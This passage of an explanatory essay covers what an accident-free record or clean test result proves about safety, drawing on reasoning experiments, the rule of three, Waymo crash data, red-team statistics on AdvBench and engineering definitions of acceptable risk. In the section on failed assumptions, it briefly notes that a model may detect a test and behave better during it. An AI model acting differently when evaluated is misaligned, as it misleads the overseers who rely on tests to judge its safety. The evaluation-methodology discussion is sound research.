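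That is persuasive about what to believe, but people also have to decide what to do when they are unsure. Two regulators might agree that the shop's system has an 18.5% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether the shop may use it, because they place the burden of proof differently. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some good arguments from ignorance do not depend on assuming that evidence against the conclusion would have been found if the conclusion were false. The presumption of innocence may be an example, since a court acquits when guilt is not proved, without assuming that proof would have turned up if the defendant were guilty.

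### What people do when they know how good the search was

In a 2004 experiment, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people without training in probability respond to missing evidence in roughly this way. Participants judged arguments in short invented dialogues, including some about whether a drug had side effects. The evidence came from either one study or 50, and the character hearing the argument already believed the conclusion weakly or strongly. Participants found arguments from negative evidence less convincing than arguments from positive evidence, gave more weight to 50 studies than to one, and took account of what the listener already believed. All three results fit the Bayesian account.

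The experiment covered only two topics, and Hahn and colleagues conceded that the difference between one study and 50 "seems impossible to ignore". More studies can also be falsely reassuring. If all 50 stopped after a month, none would find a side effect that takes a year to appear.

Hahn and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 73 people, mostly students, on four other topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. This time they varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of studies. One version cited a research body and another cited passers-by in a television street interview. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from the more reliable sources averaged 5.58 and the others 3.21. Positive arguments again scored higher than negative ones, but only by 4.53 to 4.27, so the source affected people's ratings much more than whether the evidence was positive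 or negative.

In another experiment, 72 undergraduates judged what they could conclude from sources such as a railway timetable and a newspaper archive. A timetable is supposed to list every stop, so a missing station is good evidence that the train does not stop there. Philosophers call this kind of completeness "epistemic closure". Finding no report of a secret treaty in a newspaper archive is weaker evidence that there was no treaty, because newspapers do not report them all. The students' ratings varied widely between sources, but they always found missing evidence less convincing than a direct positive statement.

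These participants were mainly students, and few of the topics concerned safety. In the largest study of the general public, reported in *Public health reasoning* (Cummings, 2013), 879 people aged 18 to 65 completed a postal questionnaire about public health. Cummings recruited most of them in places such as hospitals, staff canteens and health clubs. Each person read eight passages and answered questions designed to look like a reading comprehension test.

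Eight of the passages across the three versions of the questionnaire dealt with missing evidence. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, reprints one about a new asthma drug. In it, the manufacturer has tested the drug on several thousand adults and children in North America, Britain and Europe. An independent committee considers all the available evidence and concludes that there is no evidence that the drug is unsafe. Readers had to answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether the drug was safe, and explain their answer.

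Cummings varied how much research existed and how thoroughly anyone had reviewed it. Half of the scenarios were real and half invented. These are the percentages of readers who drew the conclusion that the lack of evidence suggested, which in most cases was that something was safe:

| What the passage described | Invented scenario | Real scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of research, thorough review | Asthma drug: 68.4% | Scrapie: 71.4% |
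| Plenty of research, poor review | Food additive: 33.0% | Genetically modified food: 17.6% |
| Too little research, thorough review | Source of food poisoning: 16.6% | Swine flu vaccine: 25.3% |
| Too little research, poor review | Chemicals from a factory: 10.3% | BSE: 20.0% |

Readers were far more willing to conclude that something was safe when there had been a lot of research and someone had examined it properly. Their explanations suggest that they noticed this difference. Several rejected the assurance about the food additive because the scientist giving it had not read much of the research. One man compared BSE to asbestosis, a lung disease that he said could appear 30 years after exposure, and asked how anyone could know so soon. Another man thought that 40 years of use and numerous tests of the additive suggested safety, but said this "doesn't constitute proof of it".

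There are good reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. Each combination of conditions had only one invented and one real topic, so the gap between the asthma drug and the factory chemicals may partly reflect how people feel about medicines and pollution. In the real scenarios, more people accepted the reassurance about BSE than the one about genetically modified food, contrary to the expected order. Most people who did not draw the conclusion answered "don't know", which Cummings counts as rejecting it. This is a fair way to measure who was reassured, but it does not mean that the others thought the product dangerous.

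The significance tests are also unreliable. In one comparison, Cummings concludes that a chi-square value of 58.097 shows no significant difference because it is larger than 0.05. But 0.05 is a threshold for p-values, and a large chi-square value normally indicates a real difference. Even so, with 293 people answering each version, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 68% and 10%.

*Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, a study of reasoning about legal evidence, found that people changed their beliefs in the direction that Bayes' theorem requires but often by the wrong amount. The study is therefore better evidence that people can tell a good search from a poor one than that they can judge how much each should reassure them. A customer might correctly find checked transcripts more reassuring than unchecked ones and still be far too reassured by the unchecked ones.

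### When the silence comes from someone with a motive

People also consider who left the information out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students to assess an applicant for a mathematics degree. Some read a reference from his mathematics teacher that said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. These students thought less of him afterwards, presumably because a teacher who knew he was good at mathematics would have said so. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met him once a term and might not have known how good he was.

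In the main experiment of *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 British participants read about politicians who ignored a question about whether their government's tax reforms had worked. Participants tended to infer that the true answer was unwelcome to the politician. They inferred this more strongly when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal.

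The same logic applies to withheld reports, although neither experiment was about safety. Suppose the firm behind the shop's AI system counts complaints from all its clients and would want to advertise a low number. The firm is then more likely to withhold a high number than a low one. The weight of its silence is above 1, so a client should become more worried if the firm refuses to share the number. Customers have no reason to hide a bad experience, so a sensible listener would treat their silence differently from the firm's.

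### What people learn from uneventful use

Most people who use an AI system never read a description of how anyone searched for harm. They learn about the system by using it, and research on learning from experience is less encouraging.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about gambles. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making a choice that counted. One decision was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. About a third of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with about seven in ten of those who sampled. Those who sampled behaved as if the rare loss mattered less than its probability warranted.

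They had usually sampled only a little, with a median of 15 draws across the two options. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has nearly an even chance of never seeing the loss. Many of these people were therefore relying on a sample that made the gamble look better than it was, though they could have kept sampling. A customer who has had seven helpful conversations with the shop's system is in a similar position, except that the failures that matter may be far rarer than one in ten.

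Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that near misses can make people less careful, even though they ought to make people more careful. A near miss is an event in which harm could easily have happened but didn't. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck much as they judged the manager of a successful one. In another, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when bad weather threatened. Those who knew that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to drive on, which Dillon and Tinsley attributed to a lower sense of risk.

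Surviving a danger is sometimes evidence of resilience, as when a bridge withstands a flood. But a near miss also reveals a hazard. Suppose the shop's system tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and he reads the warning on the bottle in time. No one is harmed, but the transcript shows that the system gives dangerous advice, so the manager would be wrong to count this conversation as evidence that the system is safe.

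People can be sensitive to the quality of a search, as Cummings found, and still be easily reassured by good luck, because the participants in these studies had different information. Cummings told her readers how much research there was and who had reviewed it. People who learn from experience have to judge for themselves how much their run of good outcomes could have revealed, and nothing in the run prompts them to do so. The near-miss experiments are harder to reconcile with good reasoning, because the participants knew about the danger and many were still reassured.

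The same contrast may explain an apparent tension in Cummings's work. She writes that when officials say there is no evidence of harm, the public almost automatically concludes that there is no harm, yet only 10% of her readers drew that conclusion about the factory chemicals. Her passages described the search for evidence, whereas she notes that official statements only occasionally include the details that would make listeners more cautious.

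A group of users can reach a false conclusion even if every member reasons well from what they have seen. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* cites research in which seemingly unbiased search methods produced biased collections of evidence. For example, people who get a bad answer from a chatbot early on may stop using it. The remaining users will then have had mostly good experiences, so their reports will understate how much trouble the chatbot has caused.

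None of these experiments gave people both a description of the search and a long period of uneventful use. They therefore don't show how much a customer would still trust the shop's system if he had used it happily for a year and then learned that nobody had ever checked the transcripts.

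## How much a record without accidents can prove

If somebody would have noticed any harm, the online shop's 10,000 conversations with no recorded harm put an easily calculated limit on how often its AI system can be causing harm, but they do not show that the system is harmless.

### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation has the same small chance, p, of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that one conversation passes without harm is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 3%, 100 conversations in a row would pass without harm only about 5% of the time. Someone who has seen 100 conversations without harm therefore has reason to doubt that the rate is as high as 3%.

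Statisticians commonly treat a 5% chance as the point where luck stops being a good explanation. The highest harm rate that remains plausible is then the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3, near enough. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some who had taken up endoscopic surgery were claiming that none of their patients had died. They recommended the rule for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above 6%.

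The figure 3 ÷ n is called the 95% upper bound, but the chance that the true rate is lower is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before seeing the record.

For the shop, the bound is 3 harms in 10,000 conversations. If a large retailer adopted the same system and held a million conversations a day, the clean record would be compatible with as many as 300 harms a day. Under a stricter standard, which allows only a 1% chance of luck producing the clean record, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the 300 becomes 460. Three hundred harms a day might be tolerable if the system gave customers the wrong delivery date, but not if it told them to mix bleach with an acid.

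The calculation also assumes that the retailer would have recorded every harm. If it notices only one in ten, a harm rate of 30 in 10,000 would produce only 3 recorded harms in 10,000 conversations, so the bound is ten times higher and the retailer might be causing 3,000 harms a day. In general, the bound is 3 ÷ (n × d), where d is the share of harms that somebody notices. Finding no harm in 1,000 transcripts with a check that catches every harm therefore proves as much as recording none in 10,000 conversations when nine harms out of ten go unnoticed.

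An upper bound is the highest rate of harm that fits the record reasonably well, and using it as an estimate can lead to mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the shop's staff give harmful answers in 1 conversation in 1,000, and a new AI system has had 1,000 conversations without a harmful answer. The upper bound on the system's harm rate is 3 in 1,000, so a manager who treated that as its actual rate would keep the staff, even if the system was safer.

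Adding bounds together causes a different error. The result is more pessimistic than the 5% standard intends, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If the manager lists ten kinds of harm and adds up a bound of 3 in 10,000 for each, she gets 30 in 10,000. But the shop recorded no harm of any kind, so the bound for all ten together is still 3 in 10,000.

### Failures too rare to wait for

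By the same rule, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure to show that something goes wrong less than once in a million uses. That may be feasible for a chatbot, but aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. Designers of such life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion over a flight of one to ten hours.

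In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

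A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less strict than it may sound when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a system that fails at this rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

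Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. By the same formula, someone who knew only about the shop's 10,000 conversations without harm should give even odds of at least one harm in the next 10,000. At a million conversations a day, the chance of getting through the first day without harm would be about 1%.

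Few people who have designed or inspected a system are that ignorant about it, but any confidence beyond what the test justifies must come from somewhere else. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and is willing to test it for a thousand. She would have to believe the odds were almost that good before starting the test.

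Testing can verify some demanding targets when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could try an input every tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to about 16 months. Flight-control software is hard to test because it handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in every hour of flight. Similarly, a test long enough for a small shop's chatbot may be far too short for a service with a million conversations a day.

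*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Cheaper computing has made such testing easier. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but that this left doubt about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limit that other writers had attributed to them, because what testers can prove depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

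### How far a car has to drive

This arithmetic suits self-driving cars because their operators count both miles and crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill people less often than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

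That is the best case, since even a very good car will eventually be in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. The relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so researchers would need to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. As cars become safer, measuring their safety takes more miles because crashes are rarer.

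Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, runs driverless taxis in American cities. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It also reported that they had been in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same five areas.

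The total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's best case, but it does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. That calculation applies only if there are no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. On its safety website, with data up to December 2025, the company said it had not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. Its cars covered about 100 million miles in the following six months. At that pace they would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

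The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. By December 2025 the cars had driven 170.7 million miles and been in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Average human drivers would have been in about 38 over the same distance, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

A record without serious crashes is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more miles. Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Austin, because its cars had none in either city. In Los Angeles the cars had driven 37.9 million miles, over which human drivers would have had between five and six serious crashes. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of having none would have been about 0.3%. In Austin they had driven only 10.7 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two, so the chance would have been about one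 in seven.

Differences in crash reporting also affect the comparison. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage or injury, while the American road safety agency estimates that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its overall injury figures but not in its serious-injury figures, which may therefore understate its advantage.

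An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety offers some confirmation. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That reduction is large, though smaller than the one Waymo calculates for injury crashes.

The record now supports the claim that Waymo's taxis are in far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. It does not yet support the same claim about deaths, or about driving in snow, which the cities in the December data hardly get. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also pointed out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The average also includes people who drive drunk, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo says it lacks the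 mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone.

Besides counting miles, researchers can learn about deaths by simulating crashes. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence if the simulation is accurate, but it covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

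One of the researchers who later reworked the RAND calculation objected that it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, the researcher argued that nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking precautions, and that safe miles add to whatever confidence those precautions justify. The researcher conceded that strong claims would still be hard to prove. This approach makes better use of what engineers know, but someone who doubts the precautions will still need the evidence from miles driven.

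### What 520 clean answers say about an AI model

AI developers often test a model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change people's confidence that a model is safe. The main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests.

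Kaur compares two possibilities: that the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate, and that it does so at half that rate, which counts as acceptable. The weight of a clean result is the same kind of ratio as the weight of silence at the shop. For a worrying rate p and n prompts, it is

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The results for 520 prompts depend heavily on how rare the harm is:

| Worrying harm rate | Chance that a model this harmful gives 520 clean answers | Weight of the clean result | Belief in danger, starting from 50% | Clean answers needed to cut the odds of danger tenfold |
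|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 6.8% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

A clean result is strong evidence against the model giving a harmful answer once in 100 prompts. It is very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because more than half of the models with that rate would also have passed. Choosing a safer model for comparison makes little difference. Even against a model that never gave a harmful answer, the weight at 1 in 1,000 would be 0.59.

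How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should want the odds of danger cut a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean answers at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

Kaur also calculates when this kind of testing stops being useful. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for these harms, developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for more prompts. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and with ten million independent prompts, testing would stay useful for harms up to a hundred times rarer. But it would be difficult to write ten million prompts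 that really test different things.

Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable model, since the worrying one would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the acceptable one between two and three. The finding therefore doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh a known failure. A single failure is a good result in this comparison, but it may be a terrible one if the harmful answer was a working recipe for a weapon. Kaur also notes that a reproducible failure is strong evidence that the model can give the harmful answer, while a clean result is almost no evidence about whether it can.

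A developer can always report an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. For 520 clean answers, that bound is about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends publishing this figure rather than just saying that testers saw no harmful answers.

### Why better detection helps more than more prompts

If one customer in 50,000 asks the shop's system about mixing two particular cleaning products, and the system gives dangerous advice half the time, the harm rate is 1 in 100,000. The shop would need to check about 300,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. A tester who thought to ask the question directly would have a 99.9% chance of seeing it within ten attempts.

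Kaur makes the same point about skilled red teaming. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful answer out of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, times as likely to fail with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages for the team are illustrative.

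Even a team that is good at breaking models may provide little evidence when it fails. If it succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would have a weight of only 0.67. Five separate failures by this team would provide slightly less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence of which kind it had faced. Kaur therefore objects to reporting only how often attacks succeed.

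A developer can measure how good a testing team is by having it test a model already known to be capable of the harm, much as one tests a smoke alarm with smoke before relying on its silence. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Estimating how often the team gets a harmful answer from acceptable models is harder, because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable.

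### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume the trials are independent. But if 3,000 of the shop's customers asked where their parcel was, the system in effect answered one question 3,000 times. Sets of test prompts have the same weakness, since their writers often produce many versions of one request. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 50.

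A backup can also add little safety if it tends to fail when the main system does. The shop might add a second AI system to check the first, reasoning that if each misses one dangerous question in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. That is true only if they fail independently. If both find the same questions hard, they could both miss close to one in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing may not reveal whether separately written programs fail independently. They considered programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each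 processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The problem is worse if the sample does not represent real use, because the bound then does not apply to real use. A system could answer every test prompt safely and still fail on most of the questions that customers ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. They may still resemble what attackers write, as intended, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Even a sample of realistic prompts is unrepresentative if the model detects a test and behaves better in it.

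A change to the system can make the record out of date. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make things. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. If the shop's supplier updates the AI model after 10,000 clean conversations and the new version has held 500, its own record supports a bound of only 6 in 1,000. The earlier conversations count only as far as the shop has reason to think the two versions behave alike.

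Waymo faces the same problem, because its 270 million miles combine many versions of its software. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and it notes that recent versions account for most of the distance. The pooled record is good evidence about the fleet's performance over the whole period, but weaker evidence about a newly released version.

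A supplier's earlier successes can help fill that gap, though less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini treat each new product made by the same method as a trial. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, n successes in n trials give a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next product will succeed. After eight safe releases, the probability that the ninth will be safe is 90%. To reach 99.9% from the record alone, the supplier would need 998 safe releases in a row.

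## Safety as acceptable risk: the engineering definitions

Engineers can treat a long accident-free record as evidence of safety, but they formally define safety in terms of the risk a system poses from now on.

### Five definitions

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance wrote that a thing is safe "if its risks are judged to be acceptable". He treated measuring risk as scientific work and judging safety as a matter of personal and social values. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a pesticide will make ill each year, but she has no special expertise in deciding whether that is too many.

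International standards use similar wording. Committees that write product standards take their safety vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery from doing harm, such as the automatic shutdown on a boiler, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. The US Department of Defense has its own standard, MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012).

| Source | Definition | What sets the limit |
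|---|---|---|
| Lowrance | A thing is safe "if its risks are judged to be acceptable" | Personal and social judgement |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014 edition) | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | The current values of society |
| IEC 61508 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | The current values of society |
| ISO 26262 | "absence of unreasonable risk" | Society's moral standards, applied to the situation |
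| MIL-STD-882E | "freedom from conditions that can cause" injury, illness, death, or damage to property or the environment | No limit in the definition itself |

Unlike the other definitions, the military one leaves no room for acceptable risk. Read literally, it makes every kitchen knife unsafe. But the Department of Defense also defines "system safety", the engineering work, as the effort to achieve acceptable risk within the limits of cost, time and military usefulness. Fairley, Pyster and Squires, in *System Safety*, a reference article for systems engineers, similarly distinguish safety, meaning freedom from harm, from a discipline that minimises hazards. On this view, safety is an ideal, and engineers may stop reducing risk once it is acceptable.

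The difference matters when someone accepts a large risk. MIL-STD-882E combines severity and likelihood into four levels of risk, from Low to High, and the responsible official may accept even a High risk if a representative of the users agrees. The equipment is then safe under Lowrance's definition, at least if the official was the right person to judge, but under the military definition the official has approved dangerous equipment without having to call it safe. A hazard that could kill someone is always rated above Low, however unlikely it is, unless engineers remove it altogether, and training and warning signs do not count as removing it.

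Once someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, engineers can turn that decision into a target for a particular part. Suppose a boiler would burst once in ten years without protection, and the acceptable rate is once in 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown then has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That puts it at the third of four "safety integrity levels". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) lists the levels with their failure rates.

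Guide 51 also advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective, because people may take it as a guarantee that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer who called British beef safe, reached the same conclusion about the word several years later.

### Luck, accidents and systems that work as designed

These definitions concern what could happen in the future, so neither a clean record nor an accident by itself establishes whether something is safe.

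NASA's space shuttles flew 24 missions without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. In an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was still 79%, so the record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, which was a warning. Feynman objected that NASA had treated the success of those flights as evidence of safety.

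Suppose that an airliner is estimated to have one fatal crash per 10 million flights on average, and that regulators consider this risk acceptable. If the estimate is correct, there is a 39% chance of at least one crash over 5 million flights, so the regulators may have been right even if one happens. The chance of a crash within the first 1,000 flights would be only 1 in 10,000, so investigators should doubt the estimate if one happens that early. A crash may also reveal a hazard that nobody had considered, and engineers would then have to reassess the risk however many flights had gone well.

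A system can also work exactly as its designers specified and still kill someone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a crash in Florida in May 2016 that killed the driver, Joshua Brown, when a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify" the lorry. No part needed to break, and a test of the software against its specification could have found nothing wrong.

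Tesla had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but the investigators also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. As Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy*, Guide 51 expects designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a car is not safe merely because it would be safe if drivers followed the instructions.

Conversely, an unreliable part does not necessarily make the whole system unsafe. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

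### The benzene decision

American judges had to decide what "safe" means in a dispute over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. According to the summary in ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the evidence of ill effects was "sketchy at best" even at 10 parts per million.

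An appeals court rejected the new limit, saying that the law did not let OSHA pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs". In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court agreed with the result. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call it unsafe to drive a car or breathe city air. In his view, a workplace was unsafe only if it exposed workers to a significant risk of harm. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

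Lawyers often cite this as the Court's holding, but only four of the nine justices endorsed it. Justice Stevens wrote the opinion, two justices joined it in full, and Justice Powell joined most of it. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit for a different reason, and the other four dissented.

Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. Justice Marshall objected in his dissent that regulators often have to act before science can supply such an estimate, and that workers would bear the risk while regulators waited. OSHA later estimated the risk and restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Stevens's reading of "safe" is close to an engineer's, but under it workers remained subject to the higher limit for seven years because OSHA lacked the evidence he required.

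### Who decides what is acceptable

In MIL-STD-882E, an acceptable risk is one that the "appropriate acceptance authority" will accept without further precautions. The international standards base acceptable risk on the values of society, but someone still has to make the decision on society's behalf. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision and to see how it divides the benefits and risks.

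Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and elected and public bodies should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over this decision and justify doing so by citing a race with China and speculative dangers. Singhal gives the example of Meta, which has promised to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" but decides for itself what is acceptable.

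A company could reply that it needs some limit until legislators set one, and that publishing its limit lets others criticise it. This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement, but a less convincing reason to let the company set the limit permanently, because the company gains from a generous limit while other people bear much of the risk.

Starr's division of labour is also less clear in practice. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, because people accept risks of that size in daily life. Engineers can reasonably propose numbers if somebody else has the power to reject them. But they also make value judgements before they calculate any number, such as which harms to count and how to add them up. Starr observed that people may consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people each disabled for a day, and an engineer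 who reports only the total days of disability ignores that difference.

Philip Koopman's objection to "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety used for cars, is partly about how harm is distributed. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen argued that industry standards concentrate on hazards engineers have identified and assume that a human driver will handle the rest. A car without a driver has to cope with surprises, recognise when conditions exceed its limits, and obey legal and ethical constraints. If a fleet of driverless taxis halved road deaths but killed more children at crossings, its total risk might look reasonable, but many people would still refuse to call it safe.

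ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by society's moral standards, so its wording already covers the concern Koopman raises. But a test engineer cannot check a car against those moral standards until someone has turned them into specific requirements, such as a limit on the risk to pedestrians. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest as a criticism of how engineers apply the definition.

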